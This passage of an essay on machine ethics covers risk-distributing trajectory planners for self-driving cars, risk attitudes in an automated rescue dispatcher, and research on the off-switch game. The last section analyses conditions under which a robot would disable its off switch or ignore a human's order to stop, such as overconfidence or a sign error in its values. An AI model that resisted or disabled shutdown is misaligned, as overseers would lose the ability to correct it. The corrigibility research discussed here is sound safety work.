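Equal weights therefore do not give the measures equal influence. Risks are small because they include the probability of a collision, which worst harm leaves out. The exponent γ should correct for this by shrinking the worst-harm measure. This works when harms are low, since a harm of 0.1 becomes 0.001 when γ is 3. But a harm of 1 stays at 1 for any γ, so in this example a larger γ only widens the gap between A and B.

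### Responsibility and a limit on risk

The planner also gives less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger. Each road user has a responsibility value r, from 0 to just below 1, and the planner deducts that share of their risk from the total. To assign r, it calculates the area a person could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a cyclist runs a red light and the possible collision lies outside the area the cyclist could legally reach, the cyclist counts as responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues defend this as fair and as a deterrent, since pedestrians might otherwise step in front of self-driving cars, knowing the cars will stop.

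As the 2022 paper describes it, the planner subtracts w_T × r × R for each responsible person. But if there are three road users and a pedestrian is responsible, the pedestrian's risk adds only a third of R to the average. If r is 0.5, the deduction is larger than the contribution, so greater danger to the pedestrian lowers this part of the cost. This would reward the car for endangering the rule-breaker, although the paper says its choice of weight prevents that. Geisslinger's thesis corrects the problem by dividing the deduction by the number of road users, so that a responsible person's risk counts for less but never lowers the cost.

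The maximum acceptable risk differs from the weights because speed and comfort cannot compensate for exceeding it. In one simulation, the car follows a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the planner overtakes because the time saved outweighs the added risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, without a programmed rule about overtaking. If every available trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner minimises only the risk cost. The limit cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move.

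### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

The team tested the planner in about 2,000 traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which leaves risk out when it scores trajectories. With equal weights, the ethical planner exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to lower peak risks than the selfish one did, while the risks to the car itself were similar.

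Geisslinger's thesis repeated the comparison with weights from a survey and added up the harm in the crashes that occurred. The third row is the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to unprotected people.

| Harm to | Ethical | Selfish | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own occupants | 9.48 | 8.97 | 12.30 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people | 1.50 | 3.41 | 7.75 |
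| People in other vehicles | 4.23 | 3.16 | 8.63 |
| Total | 15.21 | 15.54 | 28.68 |

Taking risk into account nearly halved the total harm, even when the planner was selfish. The ethical planner caused only 2 per cent less total harm than the selfish one, but it cut harm to unprotected people by more than half. The added harm to people in other vehicles was about twice the added harm to the car's own occupants, so Geisslinger's description of this as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to the self-driving car is incomplete.

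The case for combining several principles is weaker than the case for considering risk. A planner that minimised only total risk caused total harm of 14.90, slightly less than the ethical planner, and harm to unprotected people of 1.58, almost as little as the ethical planner. Minimising inequality alone reduced harm to unprotected people to 0.89 but raised the total to 20.24. Minimising the worst harm alone is supposed to protect the worst-off, but it caused total harm of 27.91 and harm to unprotected people of 5.10. The latter was more than under the selfish planner, apparently because the principle ignored how likely each collision was.

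The risk limit made more difference than the choice between selfish and ethical weights. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of one in a million raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulation's other vehicles, which follow fixed paths and never react, so a car that slows down out of caution may get hit from behind.

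The fixed paths also made it impossible to test the responsibility rule, because only the self-driving car could ever avoid a crash. The scenarios were deliberately hard, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved at most half of them. The figures are useful for comparing planners, but they do not predict injuries on real roads, and a few more or fewer crashes could change the smaller differences.

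### A learned planner and other people's view of the risk

Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) uses the same three measures to train a planner by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The reward covers ordinary driving, such as keeping up speed and reaching the destination. The risk measures form a separate cost, and training has to keep its expected total under a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in traffic recordings, so training replays them more often than routine ones.

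Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenarios recorded on American roads and tested it on 75 others. Under the strictest cost limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 for the ethical version, 0.099 for a selfish version, and 0.398 for a standard system trained without a risk cost. The ethical version also had the lowest risk to its own car, at 0.029, against 0.041 for the selfish version and 0.082 for the standard system. Li and Okhrin conclude that considering other people makes the car itself safer, which is plausible because a driver who leaves a cyclist more room also has more time to react. But under the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk to its own car, 0.025 against 0.031, and the results varied a lot between scenarios.

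Learning also makes the principles harder to trace. An engineer can list the costs of trajectories A and B in the Munich planner and see why it chose B. In the learned system, the principles influence training, but a neural network makes the choice. The cost limit applies to the average over many situations, so it guarantees nothing about a particular manoeuvre.

Both systems calculate risk from what the car knows. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that other people may face a different risk because they know different things. A self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may be sure that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver has no idea that it is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore had the car estimate how uncertain other road users were about its movements, and compared three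 costs in 683 simulated scenarios:

- the egoistic cost counts risk from the car's own perspective
- the altruistic cost counts risk from the other road users' perspectives
- the collective cost is the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs

Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic cost performed worst overall, putting the car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the collective cost did. The collective planner merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and waited for a wider gap when they could not.

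These percentages describe estimated risk, not crashes, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because good models of it hardly exist yet. They also criticize the Munich planner for ignoring differences in how badly a crash would hurt each party and in what people can see. The second criticism is right, but the first is mistaken, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist a far higher value than a driver.

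### The value judgements in the code

Geisslinger and colleagues avoid saying whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, but both get the same value on their harm scale. H is the probability of *at least* a serious injury, so a crash certain to break someone's leg badly and a crash certain to kill them both have a harm of 1. The planner would not favor the crash that breaks the leg. Separate values for death and injury would fix this, but someone would have to choose them.

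The American data made crashes on the driver's side look worse, because someone is always in the driver's seat and the passenger seat is often empty. The team removed this difference so that front passengers would not get less protection, which made their estimate of expected harm slightly less accurate. The trade-off seems reasonable, but it means they chose fairness over accuracy before the planner scored any trajectories.

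Geisslinger used an online survey to derive the weights. Respondents chose between two distributions of risk without knowing which person they would be, an idea that also comes from Rawls. In one question, option A gave one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other unharmed. Option B gave the first person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1. The total risk is the same, but A has the lower worst harm and B spreads the risk more evenly. Geisslinger calculated each respondent's weights from nine such answers. The averages for 247 people were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for worst harm and 11.7 per cent for equality.

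Four in five participants were men, and most were German and in their twenties, so the averages do not represent the public. Geisslinger acknowledges this, and that an average of opposed views is a compromise, not a consensus. The survey also used chances of 20 per cent or more and compared worst harms without the exponent γ, whereas collision probabilities on the road are usually tiny and the planner applies the exponent. A weight of 34.7 per cent may therefore have a very different effect in the car from the one participants intended.

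According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Conflict between principles is hardly a flaw, since the weights exist to settle it. The objection about context is more serious, because Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and the people with the worst prospects in life, whereas the planner counts as worst-off whoever would suffer most in a collision, even if that collision will almost certainly never happen.

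Nobody has yet set the maximum acceptable risk for real traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to society, and point out that speed limits already reflect a similar judgement without putting a number on the risk. A numerical limit can also mislead, because one in ten million is the risk for only two seconds of driving. A car that stayed exactly at that limit for an hour would pass through 1,800 such periods. If replanning removed none of the risk, the car would seriously injure someone about once every 5,600 hours, or every 280,000 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour. The public would probably want to know the risk per journey, which a limit per trajectory does not cap.

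Cyclists get most of their protection because a collision would hurt them more, which raises their risk and gives the planner more to gain by reducing it. A risk of 0.01 still counts the same for a cyclist as for a driver, so this protection doesn't depend on giving cyclists' risk extra weight. The inequality measure goes further when a cyclist has the highest risk, because it favours reducing that risk even if total risk rises somewhat. The responsibility rule also assigns every motor vehicle a small r, however well its driver behaves, on the grounds that heavy, fast machines bring most of the danger to the road. This slightly discounts motorists' risk, and is the only part of the planner that gives cyclists priority because of the kind of road user they are rather than how badly they would be hurt.

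In Li and Okhrin's system, the risk cost treats all road users alike, but the ordinary driving reward deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also deducts 15 for driving off the road. Treating that as equal to hitting a pedestrian would be hard to defend as an ethical principle, though the separate risk cost partly makes up for it. The penalties still reflect a judgement about the value of a person's safety, which a reader looking for the ethics might miss because it sits among the technical settings.

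### German rules and European recommendations

The planner's designers drew their principles from 20 rules for automated driving that a German government commission issued in 2017 and 20 recommendations that a European Commission expert group issued in 2020. Geisslinger picks out the ones that apply to a car's decisions.

| German commission | European expert group |
|---|---|
| Design cars so that dilemmas do not arise | Manage dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk |
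| Put people before animals and property | Correct inequalities in vulnerability among road users |
| Do not offset lives against each other or sacrifice bystanders | Give users choices and seek their informed consent |
| Do not judge people by characteristics such as age or gender | Promote a culture of responsibility |

The German rules mostly prohibit certain actions and leave open how a car should divide risk within those limits. A planner that never endangered a bystander to save its passengers could satisfy them and still leave cyclists with most of the danger. The European recommendations go further by calling for inequality to be corrected, which means changing who bears the risk. European law on fully automated vehicles now combines the two approaches. It forbids weighting by personal characteristics, requires cars to take vulnerability into account, and forbids putting the protection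 of people inside the car ahead of the protection of people outside it.

The German ban on offsetting lives is the hardest rule to put into the formula. Geisslinger finds it remarkable that the commission allowed cars to balance risks but not to offset lives. The distinction makes sense at low probabilities, where moving slightly closer to one cyclist to give two pedestrians more room does not sacrifice anyone. But if the car will certainly kill either the cyclist or both pedestrians, minimising total risk still means steering towards the cyclist. The total-risk measure has no point at which balancing risks becomes offsetting lives, so a planner that obeyed the German rule would need a separate constraint for near-certain harm.

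Spreading risk thus makes dilemmas rarer but doesn't settle what a car should do in one. Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a book on self-driving cars that the public will have to decide whom the cars save. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, calls this conclusion a hard pill to swallow. Paulo and Kirchmair's position is stronger than it may look, because a planner's fixed weights will determine what the car does in an unavoidable crash, whether or not anyone has discussed the choice.

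Vulnerability is also hard to separate from personal characteristics such as age. An old pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact, so a planner that took full account of vulnerability would give older people more room, but the ban on using age rules this out. The Munich planner follows the law by distinguishing only between protected and unprotected people. This is easy to justify as a safeguard against ranking people's worth, but it makes the planner underestimate the danger to some of the people it should protect most.

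Surveys that Geisslinger reviews found that many people think a car should minimise harm overall but would rather own one that protects them. If owners could set the weights freely, some would choose the selfish planner, which would put cyclists at greater risk. The European rule about people outside the car limits that choice but doesn't specify which weights would violate it.

### Judging cars by their crashes

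Companies with self-driving cars on the road mostly defend them with crash statistics. Waymo (2026), the American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes how the company's researchers match the human figures to the same kinds of vehicle, road and location, so that driving on city streets, say, is not compared with driving on motorways.

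This is much better evidence of safety than any simulation with traffic that never reacts. It also suggests that how a planner distributes risk matters less than how many crashes it prevents. In Geisslinger's tests, switching from selfish to ethical weights changed total harm by 2 per cent. A car that prevented four out of five injury crashes would be better for almost everyone, including cyclists, than one with carefully balanced weights.

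But an average does not show who benefits. Suppose human drivers in a city would have 100 injury crashes, half of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. One fleet of self-driving cars has 18 injury crashes, 9 of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. Another also has 18, all involving pedestrians or cyclists. Both operators can advertise 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, although pedestrians and cyclists are twice as likely to be in a crash with the second fleet as with the first.

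Waymo's more detailed figures, which show 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 84 per cent fewer with cyclists, rule out anything so lopsided. But they do not establish whether the cars could have protected cyclists as well as they protected pedestrians by accepting a little more risk to their passengers. The figures also exclude the times a car passed a cyclist too closely without incident, although a planner distributes most of its risk in such encounters.

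There is too little data on the worst crashes to tell whether the remaining risk is distributed fairly. Waymo's public dashboard shows 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction of 47. That implies about 50 expected crashes and about three actual ones. A planner like the Munich one already calculates a risk for each nearby road user ten times a second, so a manufacturer that used one could publish those estimates by type of road user. If regulators first checked the estimates against real crashes, they would have evidence about distribution long before enough people had been hurt to provide it.

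## A rescue dispatcher's choice between a certain and a risky rescue

The Munich planner's total-risk measure is risk-neutral. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) says that most designers of AI systems also aim for risk neutrality, largely without questioning it. Her main example is an automated rescue centre with one team and two accidents. If the team goes to Accident 1, it will certainly save one person. If it goes to Accident 2, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Everything else that matters morally is equal.

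The expected number of lives saved is 1 at Accident 1 and 1.5 at Accident 2, so a risk-neutral centre sends the team to Accident 2. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose Accident 1, even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, Thoma lowers the chance of saving the three people at Accident 2 to 34 per cent. The expected number saved there is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre must still send the team to Accident 2, even though the attempt fails about two times in three and the team could certainly save the person at Accident 1.

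### Two readings of utility

Expected utility can explain some caution. In a seminar talk, also called *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma compares a certain £100 with a 50 per cent chance of £300. The gamble has the higher expected payout, £150, but many people would take the £100. For someone whose utility is the square root of the money they receive, the £100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √300, or 8.66. Taking the £100 therefore maximises that person's expected utility.

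The square root can mean two things. On the substantive reading, utility measures how good an outcome is, or how far it achieves a goal. The formula then means that £300 is only 1.73 times as valuable to this person as £100, which is plausible because people spend their first pounds on what they need most. On the formal reading, utility is any set of numbers that represents a person's preferences, provided they are consistent. The square root then represents the person's preference for the certain £100 but does not measure what money is worth to them.

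When the outcomes are lives instead of pounds, the choice of reading determines whether the centre may prefer the certain rescue. Under the square-root utility function, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.87 and the certain rescue has a utility of 1. On the substantive reading, this treats saving three people as only 1.73 times as good as saving one. But if every life counts equally, as was supposed, value is proportional to the number saved, and a centre that maximises expected value must gamble. Only the formal reading allows what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion, which is caution that goes beyond any decline in the value of additional units.

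Designers usually adopt the substantive reading without saying so. They write an objective function that measures how well the system achieves its goals, then program or train it to maximise the function's expected value. Thoma finds this approach in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook, which defines a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to maximise its performance measure. If a designer awards one point for each life saved and the system maximises expected points, it therefore cannot choose a certain rescue over a risky one that is expected to save more lives.

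Putting a square root into the objective function is a poor remedy. Suppose the centre maximises the expected square root of all the lives it has saved so far. On its first call it chooses the safe rescue, which is worth 1, over the gamble, which is worth 0.87. On its second call the safe rescue is worth √2, or 1.41, but the gamble is worth 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √4, or 1.5, so the centre gambles on that call and every call after it. Applying the square root to each call separately would keep the centre cautious, but its score would no longer measure how much good it had done.

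### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a theory that permits caution without making the third life worth less than the first. It adds an attitude to risk to the usual utilities and probabilities. List an act's possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The act's risk-weighted expected utility is:

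REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. This risk function never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious attitude is r(p) = p², which gives an unlikely improvement much less weight than its probability.

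The dispatcher's gamble has a worst outcome of 0 and a 0.5 probability of improving on that by 3. With r(p) = p², its value is 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, less than the 1 for the certain rescue. This equals the expected value of the worse of two independent attempts, since both would succeed a quarter of the time. A centre with this attitude to risk takes the gamble only if its chance of success is above 58 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a risk-neutral centre.

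Buchak's theory does not support every cautious choice that Thoma has in mind. In another example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing someone stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. Changing lanes has fewer expected deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma thinks that a reasonable person might stay in lane to rule out killing two. With r(p) = p², changing lanes also scores higher on Buchak's formula, at about −0.004 against −0.006 for staying. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of each rare harm, which does not change their order. Reversing the order takes an exponent of about 480, and a rescue centre that used that exponent would refuse the gamble unless its chance of success were at least 99.8 per cent.

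### The moral proxy problem

Since the rescue centre has no moral responsibility of its own, Thoma treats it as a proxy that decides on behalf of people. It could represent a low-level agent, such as the local authority that uses it or the coordinator it replaces. It could also represent a high-level agent, such as the designer or a regulator acting for society, whose choices determine the behaviour of many such centres. The moral proxy problem, as Thoma calls it, is the question of which agent the centre should represent.

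The answer matters because a designer makes this choice for every centre at once, while a human coordinator may face it once in a career. Suppose the choice arises in 1,000 independent calls.

| | 50% chance of saving three | 34% chance of saving three |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by always taking the certain rescue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected lives saved by always gambling | 1,500 | 1,020 |
| Standard deviation | 47 | 45 |
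| Probability that gambling saves fewer than 1,000 | practically zero | 33% |
| Buchak's value for always gambling, with r(p) = p² | 1,473 | 995 |

The standard deviation measures how far the total typically falls from its expected value. It grows with the square root of the number of calls, while the gamble's expected advantage grows in proportion to that number, so the advantage eventually exceeds the standard deviation. Thoma concludes that a proxy for a high-level agent should be risk-neutral, because the combined result is almost certain to be better.

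At 50 per cent this is very convincing, but at 34 per cent the advantage of gambling takes many more calls to show. Over 1,000 calls, always gambling does worse a third of the time, and that probability falls below half a per cent only after more than 30,000 calls. With r(p) = p², always gambling becomes the better policy only after about 1,600 calls. A county that expects 100 such calls and a manufacturer that expects 10,000 could therefore have the same attitude to risk but want different software.

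Thoma sees problems with both answers. If the machine acts for the designer, it will make choices that its users would reject on reflection, and companies or governments will gain control over decisions that used to be spread among many people. If it acts for the user, more people will almost certainly die overall. The main argument for the user's perspective is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so no company should impose one attitude on everyone. Thoma suggests that users could then have adjustable risk settings.

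That argument is weaker for a rescue centre than for most products. The county would adjust the setting, so if it chose caution, it would be choosing for the people in danger. A county also receives many calls, so it has good reason of its own to consider their combined results.

### Judging one call or the whole series

The economist Paul Samuelson told of a colleague who refused a bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, but would have accepted a hundred such bets. The dispatcher's choice has the same structure, because the gamble saves either two more people than the certain rescue or one fewer. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth less than the certain rescue for one call (0.75 against 1) and for two (1.88 against 2), but more for three (3.09 against 3).

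In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) uses this pattern to object to Buchak's theory. Suppose a coordinator with this attitude expects 1,000 calls. If she judges each call separately, she always chooses the certain rescue and saves 1,000 people, although she would have preferred the policy that saves about 1,500. She could instead choose the best plan for the whole series and stick to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. She would then choose the risky rescue every time, as a risk-neutral person would, so her caution would make no difference to what she does.

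A defender of Buchak could let people decide how far ahead to look. Thoma replies that the same risk function would then be compatible with gambling always, sometimes or never, so it would give little guidance and would not describe a stable attitude. This is less of a problem for a machine, since a programmer can set the period, for example to cover all the calls a county expects in a year. But the programmer would need some other reason to choose a year over a day or a decade.

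In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues for risk neutrality in general by considering long series of choices. In Zhao's version of the rescue case, a rescuer can either save four of ten hikers trapped by an avalanche for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving all ten. Over a long enough series of independent choices, which need not be alike, everyone except the extraordinarily cautious would prefer always to take the option with the higher expected value. Zhao then argues that people should judge a single choice by the series it belongs to.

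The aggregation argument moves from a series of rescues to a single choice. That step is open to dispute for a human coordinator, who may never face another avalanche. It is much more natural for a designer, who chooses one rule for the whole series, so the argument is stronger for software than for the coordinator it replaces.

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that cautious theories still differ from risk neutrality in several kinds of case. One is when the options have equal expected value. If the chance of saving three is exactly one in three, a cautious centre prefers the certain rescue however many calls it receives. The theories also differ when the caution is extreme, when few other choices will follow, and when the stakes are very high. Suppose a coordinator with r(p) = p² gambles on 1,000 ordinary calls and then hears of a sinking ferry. She can save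 1,000 people for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving 3,000. Even when she counts the ordinary calls together with the ferry, she should choose the certain rescue, because the ferry's stakes far outweigh the rest. Wilkinson argues that a theory matters even if it differs from expected value only in cases like this, since they are the most important ones to get right.

The long-run argument also depends on the outcomes being independent. Zhao points out that repeating a bet does not protect against loss if a single coin toss settles every repetition. A similar problem can arise when every centre uses the same software, because the centres share its mistakes. If the software estimates a 34 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 30 per cent, always choosing the risky rescue saves about 900 people in 1,000 calls, 100 fewer than always choosing the certain one, and a larger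 number of calls makes a shortfall more certain.

A gamble can also put later gambles at risk. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a person who repeatedly bets everything on a coin toss that either triples the stake or loses it. Each bet looks favourable, but the person is practically certain to end up with nothing. A centre that sends its only helicopter into a storm takes a similar risk, because a crash would also prevent every later rescue. The centre's objective function would have to include those later rescues.

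### The victims' point of view

Another argument for the gamble works for a single call. Four people are in danger, one at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2. A resident who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 25 per cent chance of rescue if the team goes to Accident 1 and a 37.5 per cent chance if it goes to Accident 2. For that resident the only outcomes are rescue and death, so even a very cautious person should prefer the higher chance. In Thoma's 34 per cent version, the gamble still offers the resident a better chance, 25.5 per cent compared with 25. The coordinator's caution concerns the total number of survivors, not any one resident's survival.

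The argument fails for residents who know they are more likely to be alone in an accident, such as farmers in a remote valley. If the centre always chooses the larger accident, the person at Accident 1 has no chance of rescue.

The expected utility formula has no term for this complaint. In Thoma's example, a harm must fall on one of two people, and both outcomes would be equally bad. Picking one person and tossing a fair coin have the same expected utility, yet the coin toss seems fairer because it gives each person a chance of escape. Buchak's theory doesn't help, because when both outcomes have the same utility, the coin toss is no better under any risk function. As with consent, a designer could include fairness in the description of the outcomes, but would then have to assign it a number.

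Thoma sets fairness aside by assuming that the centre cannot randomise. If it could, giving everyone an equal chance would save fewer people, and how many fewer would depend heavily on the odds of the risky rescue. If the risky rescue has a 50 per cent chance of success, sending the team to Accident 1 on a third of calls gives each of the four people a one-in-three chance. The centre then saves about 1,333 people in 1,000 calls instead of 1,500, a large loss. At 34 per cent, the team would go to Accident 1 on about a quarter of calls, and each person would have a 25 per cent chance. The expected total falls only from 1,020 to 1,015. Drawing lots when the options are nearly equal would therefore give people like the farmers some chance of rescue while saving almost as many people.

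### Setting the threshold

If the centre does not draw lots, the dispute about caution is over a single threshold in the software, the chance of success above which the centre attempts the risky rescue. Analysts can use decision theory to calculate the expected number of people saved at each threshold. Suppose the chance of saving three people is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent on each call.

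| Gamble if the chance is above | Expected lives saved in 1,000 calls | Calls on which nobody is saved |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (risk-neutral) | 1,667 | 222 |
| 40% | 1,660 | 180 |
| 58% (Buchak, with r(p) = p²) | 1,577 | 89 |

A threshold below 33 per cent would save fewer lives than one of 33 per cent and lead to more calls on which the team saves nobody. Above 33 per cent, the two aims conflict. Moving from 33 to 58 per cent avoids 133 failed calls, but about 90 more people die. The authority that approves the system has to decide whether that is a good exchange, and whether a failed call is bad in itself once the deaths have been counted, because mathematics cannot settle either question. The authority should also check the software's estimates near the threshold, where a small error can mean that the gamble is the worse choice.

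Thoma argues that users and designers cannot avoid the moral proxy problem by sharing the decision, because they would first have to agree on whose perspective should frame it. That seems too strong here, since a county that dislikes failed calls and a regulator that counts total deaths could bargain over the threshold without agreeing on why it is right. They might well settle on 40 per cent, which would mean 42 fewer failed calls and about 7 more deaths, because the gambles it rules out are barely better than the certain rescue.

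## The off-switch game: when a machine should let itself be stopped

A county that sets its rescue threshold badly can correct it, as long as people can still stop the software. A dispatch program cannot prevent people from stopping it, but a more capable machine might be able to, and almost any goal would give it a reason to try. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

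*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) used a simple model to show that a machine that pursues a person's goals, but is unsure what they are, can do best by leaving its off switch alone. Later researchers changed the model's assumptions one at a time, and several of the changes reverse the result. In this work, words such as "prefer" and "believe" describe patterns of choice and imply nothing about feelings.

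### Three choices

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an act whose utility to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the act and waiting. The human then allows the act, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

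The robot's purpose is to maximise the human's utility, so both players receive the same payoff. A rational human allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring yields max(U, 0). This is never less than U or 0, so the expected value of deferring is at least as high as that of acting or switching off. It is strictly higher if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

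Suppose the robot believes the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot's expected gain from leaving the switch alone is 4, because the human prevents a loss of 10 that had a 0.4 chance of occurring. The argument does not depend on the robot's attitude to risk, since deferring to a rational human never turns out worse than acting, whatever U is.

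The robot's reason to wait depends on the human's decision being linked to U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 1, half the 2 it expects from acting at once, so it would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human's decision to free information, which never makes a rational choice worse on average.

### Certainty and human error

Now let p be the probability that the act is good, and suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability q. Acting is worth 20p − 10. Deferring is worth:

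10 × p × (1 − q) − 10 × (1 − p) × q = 10(p − q)

With p = 0.6 this is 6 − 10q, so deferring is better than acting only when q is below 0.4. In general, when the act is more likely to be good than bad, deferring is better only when q is below 1 − p, the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. The robot should therefore defer only to a human who errs less often than it would.

| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a rational human | Gain from deferring | Human error rate at which the gain disappears |
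|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

This rule is sensible for choosing between two advisers but alarming for an off switch. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of itself will override a person who is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The person loses little if the robot's confidence is justified, but the off switch exists for cases where that confidence is misplaced, and in those cases it fails.

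Sometimes the robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. For less extreme cases, they assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the human allows an act worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops an act worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time and an act worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirmed that a robot without uncertainty will disable the switch if the human is imperfectly rational.

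Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it has to pick an act to propose, and if it knows nothing about what the human wants, it will propose bad ones. The loss grows with the number of acts it can choose from. Asking also has to burden the human very little. In the example with p = 0.6, acting is the better choice if the interruption lowers the human's utility by more than 4.

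The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as an important limitation. If the robot could disable the switch, learn U some other way and then decide, that would be worth 6, the same as deferring to a perfect human and more than deferring to one who sometimes errs. A machine that studied people for years would likewise move down the rows of the table and have less reason to defer as it learned.

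### A mistake in the robot's values

The theorem takes for granted that the robot's probabilities come from a correct model of what the human might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when they do not. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a machine infers a person's goals while pursuing them.)

In Carey's example, a safe act is worth 1. A risky act is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which, so the act is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates 2 + 52θ and believes the risky act is worth either 2 or 54.

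The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky act above both the safe act and shutting down, whichever value θ has. An order to stop may give it information about θ, but wouldn't change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50 whatever orders they give. These cases alone contribute an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the game can yield at best.

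Carey's robot does not refute the theorem, because the robot's beliefs violate one of the premises. But people install off switches for cases in which something has already gone wrong, and a faulty model of human values is one of the most likely faults. A robot's uncertainty protects the human only if the robot considers it possible that the act is bad.

Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the order to shut down. The human could now earn 0.9 on average by steering a working robot to the safe act and switching off a faulty one. This protection disappears if the robot can avoid the place where it would receive the order. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have earned makes the outcome depend on trivial details, such as whether the robot could gain slightly from using the switch's parts.

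Carey concludes that safety should rest on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a complete and correct model of human values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the robot's goal of serving human preferences but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop with a utility that does not depend on the task. A sign error in the task's reward would not change the value of stopping, but the design does not protect against an error in that value itself.

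### When each side knows something the other does not

Even a correct model and a rational human are not enough if the robot has information that the human lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of system version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

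| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
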